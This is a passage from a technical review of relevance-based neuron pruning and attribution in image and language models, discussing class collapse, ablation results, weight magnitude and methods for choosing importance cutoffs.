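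Hatefi and colleagues also found that pruning worked best when it started with the units whose relevance was closest to zero. Starting with the most negative ones removes units that strongly affect the output, even if their effect is to lower the score for the network's answer.

### When one class collapses

Average accuracy can hide which classes pruning harms. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *An accuracy-aware extension to lrp-based pruning for CNNs*, pruned networks for pairs of ImageNet classes and found that once one class began to lose accuracy, it often collapsed until the network gave the same answer to every image.

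They explain this as a feedback loop. When a class loses accuracy, less signal reaches its output, so LRP passes less relevance back from it. The filters that support the class then rank lower, the next round of pruning removes them, and the class loses more accuracy. The loop requires relevance to start from the output score. In Yeom and colleagues' original version, every image starts with a relevance of 1, which should weaken the loop, so the loop may not be the whole explanation.

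To prevent the collapse, Yasui and colleagues check accuracy after every step. They use the harmonic mean of the accuracies $A_c$ of the classes,

$$A=\frac{|C|}{\sum_{c\in C}1/A_c},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes. If one class has an accuracy of 100 percent and the other 20 percent, the ordinary average is 60 percent but $A$ is only 33 percent. If a step lowers $A$, they undo it and try a step half the size. Once they are down to a single filter, they test up to ten of the lowest-ranked filters and remove the one that does the least harm.

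The experiments used 30 reference images per class and no retraining. For two runs, the table gives VGG16's accuracy averaged over all pruning rates up to 95 percent, and the same average for the least accurate class at each rate.

| Method | Both classes | Worst class, run 1 | Worst class, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, with the accuracy check | 86% | 79% | 83% |
| Relevance, recalculated after each step | 75% | 49% | 40% |
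| Relevance, calculated once | 72% | 46% | 42% |
| Weight size | 43% | 34% | 33% |

Adding the accuracy check to pruning by weight size raised the average from 43 to 81 percent, higher than pruning by relevance achieved without the check. Checking accuracy on each class therefore helped more than using the better ranking. The check requires a lot of extra computation, but only once, before anyone uses the pruned network.

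### Critical, neutral and detrimental neurons

Another approach is to skip relevance and measure what each neuron does. In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) cut a neuron's connections to the next layer and record how the probability $p$ of the right class changes on each of $M$ images:

$$\xi_n=\frac1M\sum_x\frac{p^*_n(x)-p(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p^*_n$ is the probability without neuron $n$. They also run a statistical test for each class at the 5 percent level. A neuron is *neutral* if cutting it has no significant effect on any class. If it has a significant effect on at least one, it is *critical* when $\xi_n$ is negative, so that the network does worse without it, and *detrimental* when $\xi_n$ is positive.

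The method works backwards from the output, removing neutral and detrimental neurons as it identifies them. This order helps it avoid removing both of two neurons that can replace each other. Both may look neutral in the intact network, but once one is removed, the other becomes critical, and the next test shows this. In ResNet-50, the method averaged 80 percent accuracy over all pruning rates, compared with 42 percent for a version that scored all the neurons before pruning any and 31 percent for random pruning.

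The table shows how they classified the neurons in four networks, each on a task with ten classes.

| Network | Critical | Neutral | Detrimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76% | 1% | 22% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79% | 8% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| Vision transformer | 45% | 32% | 23% |

"Critical" here means only that a neuron has a detectable benefit for at least one class, so these percentages are compatible with the idea that a minority of neurons dominates. With 128 images per class, the test can detect a very small effect if it is consistent. With ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, a neuron with no real effect also has a 40 percent chance ($1-0.95^{10}$) of passing at least one. Bauvin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they would rather keep a useless neuron than lose one that a single class needs.

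Pruning neurons removed up to half of ResNet-18's parameters with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. Removing half the parameters doesn't require removing half the neurons, because a weight disappears when the neuron at either end is removed. If every layer lost 24 percent of its neurons, about 42 percent of the weights between layers would be lost too ($1-0.76^2$).

### Masking 30 percent of a language model

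In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested rankings of neurons in five language models by setting the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked ones to zero, without retraining. A "neuron" here is a row of an attention or feed-forward weight matrix, which produces one of the matrix's outputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows, three times the number of its feed-forward hidden neurons. The researchers scored each row on 128 short passages from Wikipedia and put all the rows in one ranking.

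The table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on other Wikipedia text. Before masking, the perplexity was 10.6. The combined ranking averages each row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

| Ranking | Lowest 10% masked | Lowest 30% masked | Lowest 70% masked | Highest 5% masked | Highest 30% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 16 | 66 | 17,000 | 3.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 98 | 3,900 | 650,000 | 1.4 million |
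| LRP | 219 | 830 | 8,600 | 610,000 | 8.3 million |
| Random | 40,000 | 760,000 | 2.9 million | 101 | 650,000 |
| Weight size | 2.2 million | 1.1 million | 56,000 | 22,000 | 2.0 million |

Masking the 30 percent of rows ranked least relevant by integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 98, while masking the 30 percent ranked most relevant gave 1.4 million. But masking a random 30 percent also wrecked the model, so the second result is weak evidence about the most relevant rows in particular. Llama 3.1 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above that is worse than uniform guessing, and differences between models this broken mean very little.

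Masking only 5 percent of the rows gives better evidence that the top rows matter. Masking the most relevant 5 percent raised perplexity above 600,000 under every attribution ranking, whereas masking a random 5 percent raised it to 101 in one set of three trials and to an average of about 5,600 in another. The gap between the two random results suggests that some draws included a few critical rows, like those whose removal makes a model collapse.

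Random masking is so harmful partly because each hidden neuron in a gated layer multiplies the outputs of two rows, so masking either row sets the neuron's output to zero. Masking a random 30 percent of rows therefore zeroes about 51 percent of the hidden neurons ($1-0.7^2$).

Low-ranked rows also mattered. The next table gives the model's average accuracy on eight tasks when Eswar and colleagues masked the lowest-ranked rows. The intact model scored 67.1 percent, and badly damaged models scored around 28 to 32 percent.

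| Ranking | Lowest 10% masked | Lowest 20% masked | Lowest 30% masked | Lowest 70% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 58.4% | 48.0% | 38.3% | 28.6% |
| Combined | 58.0% | 43.2% | 39.2% | 27.6% |
| LRP | 32.5% | 30.1% | 29.2% | 27.6% |
| Random | 31.3% | 31.0% | 31.6% | 32.1% |

Deleting the 70 percent with the lowest relevance left nothing useful, and deleting even 30 percent severely reduced accuracy. With integrated gradients, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 76.6 to 5.6 percent. Gemma-3-12B held up best, but its average still fell from 69.2 to 50.3 percent with the combined ranking.

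Szatkowski and colleagues could zero about half of the same model's activations with little loss, but they chose which ones to zero separately for each token, while Eswar and colleagues used one fixed list for all text. The two experiments don't remove the same units, but we'd expect the gap between their results if different tokens depend on different neurons.

In one control experiment, Eswar and colleagues masked as many rows in each layer as LRP had selected, but picked them at random within the layer. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 from masking LRP's own selection. LRP's whole advantage over random masking in this model therefore came from choosing the right layers. The same control for integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 1,301, against 98 for its own selection, so that method did find less important rows within layers.

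A ranking can be consistent and still be bad for pruning. One method scores each row by multiplying the size of its weights by the typical size of their inputs. Its rankings from 8 and from 128 passages were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.9998, but masking the 30 percent of rows it ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 360,000. LRP's rankings were far more useful, even though their correlation was lower, at 0.913.

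Gemma-3-12B may be an example of the problem with rare inputs. Masking the 10 percent of its rows that ranked lowest on that same weight-and-input score changed neither its perplexity nor its task accuracy. The part of the model that processes images is idle when the model reads text. Many of the masked rows may belong to that part, in which case they would seem useless to an engineer who tested only on text.

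### Are large weights the important ones?

The oldest pruning rule is to remove the smallest weights. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule's premise in three image classifiers. Despite its title, the paper examines individual weights rather than neurons.

Chen and colleagues ranked the weights by size and also by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. Only about a quarter of the weights in the top 10 percent of one list were also in the top 10 percent of the other, compared with the tenth expected by chance. The true agreement is probably higher. Removing one weight out of millions hardly changes accuracy, so much of the second ranking is noise in the larger networks, as they acknowledge.

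The largest weights matter as a group. When the researchers added the same small amount to each of the largest 10 percent of weights in ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random 10 percent. Multiplying or dividing the weights widened the gap, but that comparison is unfair because scaling changes large weights more.

They then set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest. The two ResNets recovered almost fully, and sometimes exceeded their original accuracy, unless the removed weights were the largest tenth. Without those weights, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10 percent, no better than guessing. The paper's abstract gives a much milder loss of 10 to 20 percent. Most of the damage came from removing weights in a narrow band around the top 0.1 percent.

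That band may have a mundane explanation. ResNets multiply each channel by a learned scale, which usually starts at 1, while most of their other weights are far smaller. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 of these scales among 11 million parameters, or 0.04 percent, and ResNet-50 has about 26,600 among 24 million, or 0.11 percent. If the ranking included the scales, they would be at the top, and fixing them at zero would shut off whole channels, which retraining could not reopen. LeNet, the third network, has no such scales, and its accuracy stayed above chance. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the "irreplaceable" weights control whether channels work and don't hold especially important knowledge.

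Weight size is a usable guide to what to prune if the network is retrained afterward, as Yeom and colleagues' results suggest, but a poor one without retraining. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, masking the 30 percent of rows with the smallest weights did at least as much damage as masking a random 30 percent.

### Inferring the original network from the pruned one

Even if a pruned network still works, there are several reasons to doubt that the surviving neurons were the ones that determined the original network's decisions.

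Networks pruned in different ways can perform equally well, even when the methods disagree about which neurons to remove. Yeom and colleagues trained small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons to separate groups of points, then removed 1,000 neurons, chosen either by LRP or by weight size. Both methods largely preserved the boundary between the groups. Yet the two methods' lists of the first 250 neurons to remove shared between 0.2 and 10 percent of their neurons, depending on the task, while random lists would share about 8 percent. The lists of the 250 neurons to keep longest also overlapped at about the level of chance in two of the three tasks. This resembles the diffused redundancy in image classifiers, where many random subsets of neurons are good enough. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* finds that selected subsets outperform random ones most clearly under strong compression,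 when few neurons remain.

Retraining makes the inference weaker still, because the surviving neurons can learn to do what the deleted ones did. Chen and colleagues' ResNets recovered from losing a tenth of their weights, which showed that the remaining weights could take over the job, but the deleted ones may have been contributing before they were removed. To find out how much they contributed, a researcher has to measure performance after deleting them but before retraining.

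Pruning also changes how concentrated relevance is. LRP distributes the same total among fewer neurons, so the average neuron's relevance must rise. Suppose 20 of 100 neurons share 80 percent of the relevance equally. If an engineer deletes the other 80 neurons, the remaining 20 hold 5 percent each, and the network no longer has a dominant minority.

How much pruning evens out the scores depends on their distribution. Suppose the engineer keeps the top 30 percent of neurons and their scores stay in the same proportions. If the scores followed an exponential distribution before pruning, the top fifth of the remaining neurons hold 35 percent of the remaining relevance, compared with 52 percent for the top fifth of the full layer. If they followed the 80/20 Pareto law, the top fifth still hold 80 percent, because the law has the same shape above any cutoff. Retraining can then make the scores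 more or less even.

Finally, the neurons that remain after pruning may not have been active in the original network. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the network's output on one image. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one neuron and −5 from another. The sum is negative, so it outputs 0. If pruning removes the source of the −5, the neuron outputs 3, and the pruned network's output may come to depend on it.

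Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately bad method to show how far this can go. At each step it removes the active neuron with the smallest activation times gradient and leaves silent neurons in place, so that some of them can become active. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images until 10 percent of the neurons remained. About 69 percent of the remaining neurons had been silent in the original network. A published method that learns which neurons to keep did much better, but about 8 percent of the neurons selected by its best version had also been silent.

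A pruned network can thus reach the original answer through a path that the original network never used. Selecting neurons by their contribution in the intact network avoids this, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing. Khakzar and colleagues compared the two methods by generating images that maximized the output through only the selected neurons. For a photograph of figs, the neurons chosen by contribution produced an image of figs, while most sets chosen by pruning produced images close to noise.

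## Choosing a threshold

Relevance scores usually decline gradually, with no obvious gap between important and unimportant neurons. A researcher who wants a list of important neurons has to choose a cutoff, and that choice can determine whether the list includes twenty percent of the neurons or some other share.

### Ten neurons, several answers

Suppose a layer has ten neurons with relevances of 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, −1 and −2. The relevances sum to 10, which is the output. The positive ones sum to 13 and the absolute values to 16. The table shows how many neurons count as important under some common rules.

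| Rule | Neurons selected |
|---|---|
| The top 20 percent of neurons | 2 |
| The top neurons, until their sum exceeds 80 percent of the output | 3 |
| The top neurons, until they hold 80 percent of the positive relevance | 4 |
| The largest neurons of either sign, until they hold 80 percent of the absolute relevance | 5 |
| Every neuron with at least 10 percent of the output | 5 |
| Every neuron up to the bend in the curve | 3 or 4 |
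| Every neuron with a larger share than a random division would give it | 3 |

Depending on the threshold, the share of the layer that counts as dominant ranges from 20 to 50 percent, even though the relevances are the same. The effective number of neurons doesn't require a threshold. Counting only positive relevance, it is 5.2 when computed from entropy and 4.2 when computed from squared shares.

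The top two neurons hold exactly 80 percent of the output, which fits the 80/20 rule, but only 62 percent of the positive relevance and 50 percent of the absolute relevance. The count also depends on wording. If the second rule said "reaches" instead of "exceeds", it would select two neurons instead of three.

A fixed percentage is useful when an engineer can keep only a limited number of neurons, but it doesn't measure concentration. A threshold of 20 percent would select two neurons out of ten even if all ten were equally relevant. A cumulative share does depend on the relevance scores. With ten equally relevant neurons, it would take eight to reach 80 percent of the total.

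Setting the threshold as a fraction of the output has a different weakness, because the result depends on how many neurons there are. When Arora and colleagues traced how a language model named a state capital, they kept neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5 percent of the output. That cutoff would select all seven neurons with positive relevance in the ten-neuron layer, but none in a layer of 1,000 equally relevant neurons.

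### Bends and chance

We can also cut where the ranked curve stops falling steeply. One way to find this bend is to draw a straight line from the first score to the last and pick the score furthest below it. In the example, that is the fourth neuron. But if we instead plot the running total of positive relevance and pick the point furthest above the diagonal, the bend is at the third neuron.

The running-total version always selects the neurons with above-average scores. It therefore finds a "bend" in almost any set of scores, including random ones. For example, if the scores come from an exponential distribution, which has no natural cutoff, it selects the top 37 percent of neurons.

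To compare the scores with chance, we can ask how large each share would be if we divided the total at random. With $n$ neurons, the $k$-th largest share would average

$$\frac1n\left(\frac1k+\frac1{k+1}+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

If positive relevance were divided at random among ten neurons, the four largest shares would average 29, 19, 14 and 11 percent. The actual shares are 38, 23, 15 and 8 percent, so the top three neurons exceed their expected shares.

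This isn't much evidence that those three neurons are special, though. About one random division in eight gives the leading neuron at least 38 percent. Only seven of the neurons have positive relevance, and if it were divided randomly among seven, the four largest shares would average 37, 23, 16 and 11 percent, which almost matches the layer's actual shares.

None of these rules tests whether the selected neurons determine the answer. Suppose the ten neurons feed only the winning class, and a rival class has a score of 7. Removing the top neuron lowers the winning score from 10 to 5, so the answer changes. If we instead keep only the top neurons, we need two of them to preserve the answer, with a combined score of 8. If the rival's score were 1, we'd have to remove three neurons to change the answer, but keeping the top neuron alone would preserve it. The number of neurons that matter therefore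 depends on the rival's score, which the relevances for the winning class don't include.

### How studies have set their cutoffs

Researchers choose some cutoffs mainly for convenience. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, studied which objects on the screen influenced the moves of programs that had learned to play the video game Pong. For each of 150 frames, they took the neurons that accounted for 90 percent of the relevance in the last hidden layer and traced only those back to the screen. This reduced noise and saved computing time, but 90 percent has no special significance. In a large layer with exponentially distributed scores, it takes 44 percent of the neurons to reach 80 percent of the relevance and 59 percent to reach 90 percent.

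A cutoff chosen for convenience does less harm if a causal test follows it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Goodfire's researchers used the top five neurons per layer only to find candidate groups, which then had to pass the ablation tests. Those tests can reject a group formed from irrelevant neurons, but they can't recover a relevant neuron that the cutoff excluded.

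The researchers checked how often their scores might miss neurons by comparing the scores with the results of an earlier study, which had used a different method to link neurons in layer 18 to arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 that the earlier study had linked to plain addition, and 14 of the 15 it had linked to questions about weekdays.

They also tested 14 settings for how finely to divide neurons into groups, along with every combination of those settings. The best single setting explained 5.74 percent of new prompts, the best six together explained 10.28 percent, and all 14 explained 10.37 percent. They used the best six. When they repeated the selection using only the prompts from which they had built the groups, they got the same six, so the choice didn't depend on having seen the test prompts.

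Xie and colleagues used their masking tests to choose α, their cutoff as a fraction of the output score. They looked for the smallest set of neurons for which masking the set changed most predictions and masking all the other neurons changed few.

The chosen threshold, α, differed between networks. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, masking the unselected neurons changed 12.1 percent of predictions at α = 0.7 but only 0.1 percent at 0.9, so α was set to 0.9. In VGG16 on ImageNet, masking changed about 13 percent of predictions at both values, but the selection grew from 41 percent of a layer at 0.7 to 66 percent at 0.9, so α was set to 0.7. Two other networks also used 0.7. Since that was the lowest value tested, a smaller selection might also have been sufficient.

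Their fixed sets of neurons for each class needed a second cutoff, the share of the class's images on which a neuron must be selected. Raising it from 60 to 90 percent had very different effects on two networks:

| Network | Cutoff | Size of the set, % of a layer | Predictions changed by masking all other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer, MNIST | 60% | 16.9% | 2.3% |
| Five-layer, MNIST | 90% | 10.4% | 59.8% |
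| 12-layer, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 13.9% | 2.4% |
| 12-layer, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 4.1% | 2.4% |

The stricter cutoff left out neurons the digit network needed, but it did not change the result of this test in the 12-layer network. No one could have predicted these results from the cutoff alone.

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) looks for a bend in the causal effect instead of in the scores. It ranks a language model's neurons by their relevance to a particular risk and changes the activations of more and more of them. It then picks the earliest cutoff after which further neurons add at most 1 percent to the effect. This avoids stopping too soon but can select many minor neurons. If each neuron's effect in the ten-neuron layer matched the size of its relevance, and the effects added up, the rule would select nine of the ten.

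### Kurtosis

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons that a language model needs for one language more than for others. They didn't rank neurons by average relevance. They used kurtosis, which measures how strongly a few extreme values stand out from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(R-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $R$ is the neuron's relevance on different texts in one language, $\mu$ is its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. They normalised kurtosis within each layer and looked for neurons above 1 for the target language and low for the others.

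Kurtosis does not depend on the scale of the scores. A neuron with a relevance of 0.01 on one text in a hundred and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while a neuron with a relevance of 5 on half the texts and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. The method can therefore select neurons that hardly matter, so the masking test that follows is essential.

The results of that test were mixed. In LLaMA2-7B, masking the neurons for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2 to 22.3 percent, while masking an equal number of random neurons lowered it only to 36.0. But masking the neurons for Chinese lowered accuracy on a Chinese test from 34.7 to 33.1 percent, while masking random neurons lowered it further, to 31.7. So at this threshold, masking the Chinese neurons did no more damage to Chinese accuracy than masking random ones, although Le and Li say their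 findings hold across a reasonable range of thresholds.

### Cutting relevance during propagation

Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, apply a cutoff while LRP is still running, without changing the network. At each hidden layer, they drop the neurons with the least relevance until they have removed a chosen share of the total, treating positive and negative relevance separately. In the simpler of two versions, they scale up the remaining scores to restore the total, then continue to the next layer.

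If we remove up to 25 percent each of the positive and the negative relevance in the ten-neuron layer, we drop the four smallest positive neurons. The remaining three rise from 5, 3 and 2 to 6.5, 3.9 and 2.6, which keeps the layer's total relevance at 10. Both negative neurons stay, because even the smaller one holds a third of the negative relevance.

This gave clearer pictures of what image classifiers responded to. As Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues removed more relevance, a larger share of what remained fell on the object in the photograph, up to a point, after which the share fell. They leave open how to find the best setting, but one option they suggest is to stop when the gain in sparsity no longer exceeds the share of relevance removed. If sparsity means the percentage of neurons set to zero, this rule keeps the neurons with above-average scores, as does cutting at the bend in the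 running total.

Pruned LRP isn't suitable for measuring how concentrated relevance is, because pruning increases the concentration. In the example, the top neuron held 38 percent of the positive relevance before pruning and 50 percent after.

### Checking whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. They tested six models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks of different kinds.

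They repeated the comparison with cutoffs from 0.05 to 5 percent and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of 0.1 percent. But 5 percent is still far below 20 or 30 percent. With a cutoff of 30 percent, two random sets would overlap by about 18 percent, so researchers would have to compare the overlap between tasks with chance before drawing the same conclusion.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the neurons a model uses when it expresses values on its own with those it uses when a prompt tells it which values to express. The number of neurons common to both cases ranged from 5,663 to 36,929 depending on the cutoffs, but these shared neurons outnumbered those specific to either case whichever cutoffs were used.

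A loose cutoff can make a result depend more on the attribution method. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons for verb agreement with two versions of RelP, which differ in whether a neuron gets credit for effects that pass through later feed-forward layers. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024. This is probably because scores further down the ranking are close together, so small changes in the method reorder the neurons.

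### One cutoff per layer or one for the network

Suppose the ten-neuron layer is followed by another layer of ten neurons, each with a relevance of 1, so the total is again 10. Selecting every neuron with a relevance above 1 gives three from the first layer and none from the second. Keeping only those three would remove the entire second layer and disconnect the first layer from the output, unless some connections bypass the second layer.

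Taking the top 30 percent of each layer avoids this, but it removes 70 percent of the second layer's relevance. Taking 80 percent of the positive relevance in each layer selects four neurons from the first and eight from the second, so the number selected depends on how concentrated each layer's relevance is.

A separate cutoff for each layer selects neurons even from layers that barely affect the answer. This matters in language models, where information can bypass any feed-forward layer through the running sum. Han and colleagues found that most of the top neurons for their tasks were in the middle and late layers, which they couldn't have seen if they had taken the same percentage from every layer. A researcher who uses one cutoff for the whole network should report how many neurons come from each layer, because the choice of layers can account for a ranking's entire advantage over random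 selection, as it did for LRP in the masking experiments of Eswar and colleagues.

Shares of the output are also harder to interpret when the neurons are in different layers. The 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues selected for the question about Dallas together accounted for at least 128 percent of the output. The total can exceed 100 percent because the same part of the output can be counted for neurons in several layers, and because negative relevance cancels some of the positive relevance.

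### One input or many

Suppose the ten-neuron layer gets a second input with the same relevances in reverse order, so that the last neuron has 5 and the first has −2. On each input, four neurons hold 80 percent of the positive relevance. If we first average each neuron's scores over the two inputs, the averages all fall between 0.75 and 1.5, and it takes eight neurons to reach 80 percent.

The averaged scores are useful for choosing one fixed set of neurons to keep, because that set has to work for both inputs. To find out how many neurons a single decision relies on, we have to select neurons for each input separately.

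A third option, used by Xie and colleagues, is to select neurons on each input separately and keep those that qualify on enough inputs. In this example, no neuron qualifies on both inputs, so a cutoff of 60 percent of inputs would reject all ten neurons. Frequency cutoffs are suitable for finding what the inputs of one class have in common, but they exclude neurons essential to a minority of inputs.

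### A procedure

No single rule is best for every purpose, but the following steps make a cutoff much easier to justify.

1. Decide what the selection is for. Someone explaining one answer can leave out many small contributors. Someone pruning a network can't assume that they are dispensable, and should choose the cutoff by how much accuracy each class or task loses. If memory is the only constraint, a fixed percentage is fine.

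2. Define the total before looking at the results. This means deciding how to treat negative relevance, whether silent neurons count, and whether to combine layers, inputs or positions in a text.

3. Plot the whole curve. In the ten-neuron layer, the top one to seven neurons hold 38, 62, 77, 85, 92, 96 and 100 percent of the positive relevance. With these figures, readers can apply any cutoff they like.

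4. Compare the scores with a random division of the total, and the effects of the selected neurons with those of random sets. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* always suppresses an equal number of random neurons as a control. It is better to draw many such sets, from the same layers as the selected neurons. The random result may not be zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), randomly chosen circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, because the altered inputs still contained clues about the answer options.

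5. Test the selection on new inputs, both by ablating the selected neurons and by ablating the others. Some neurons rank highly only because of noise. If every score were pure noise from a normal distribution, the top 20 percent would average 1.4 standard deviations above zero on the inputs used to select them, and zero on new ones.

6. Repeat the test at several cutoffs and report all the results. *RelP* (2025) does this for verb agreement by plotting faithfulness and completeness on held-out data as the threshold changes, and Arora and colleagues plot both against the size of the circuit. If a finding holds at only one cutoff, the cutoff should be part of the claim: "the top 1 percent of neurons differ between languages", for example, and not "different languages use different neurons".
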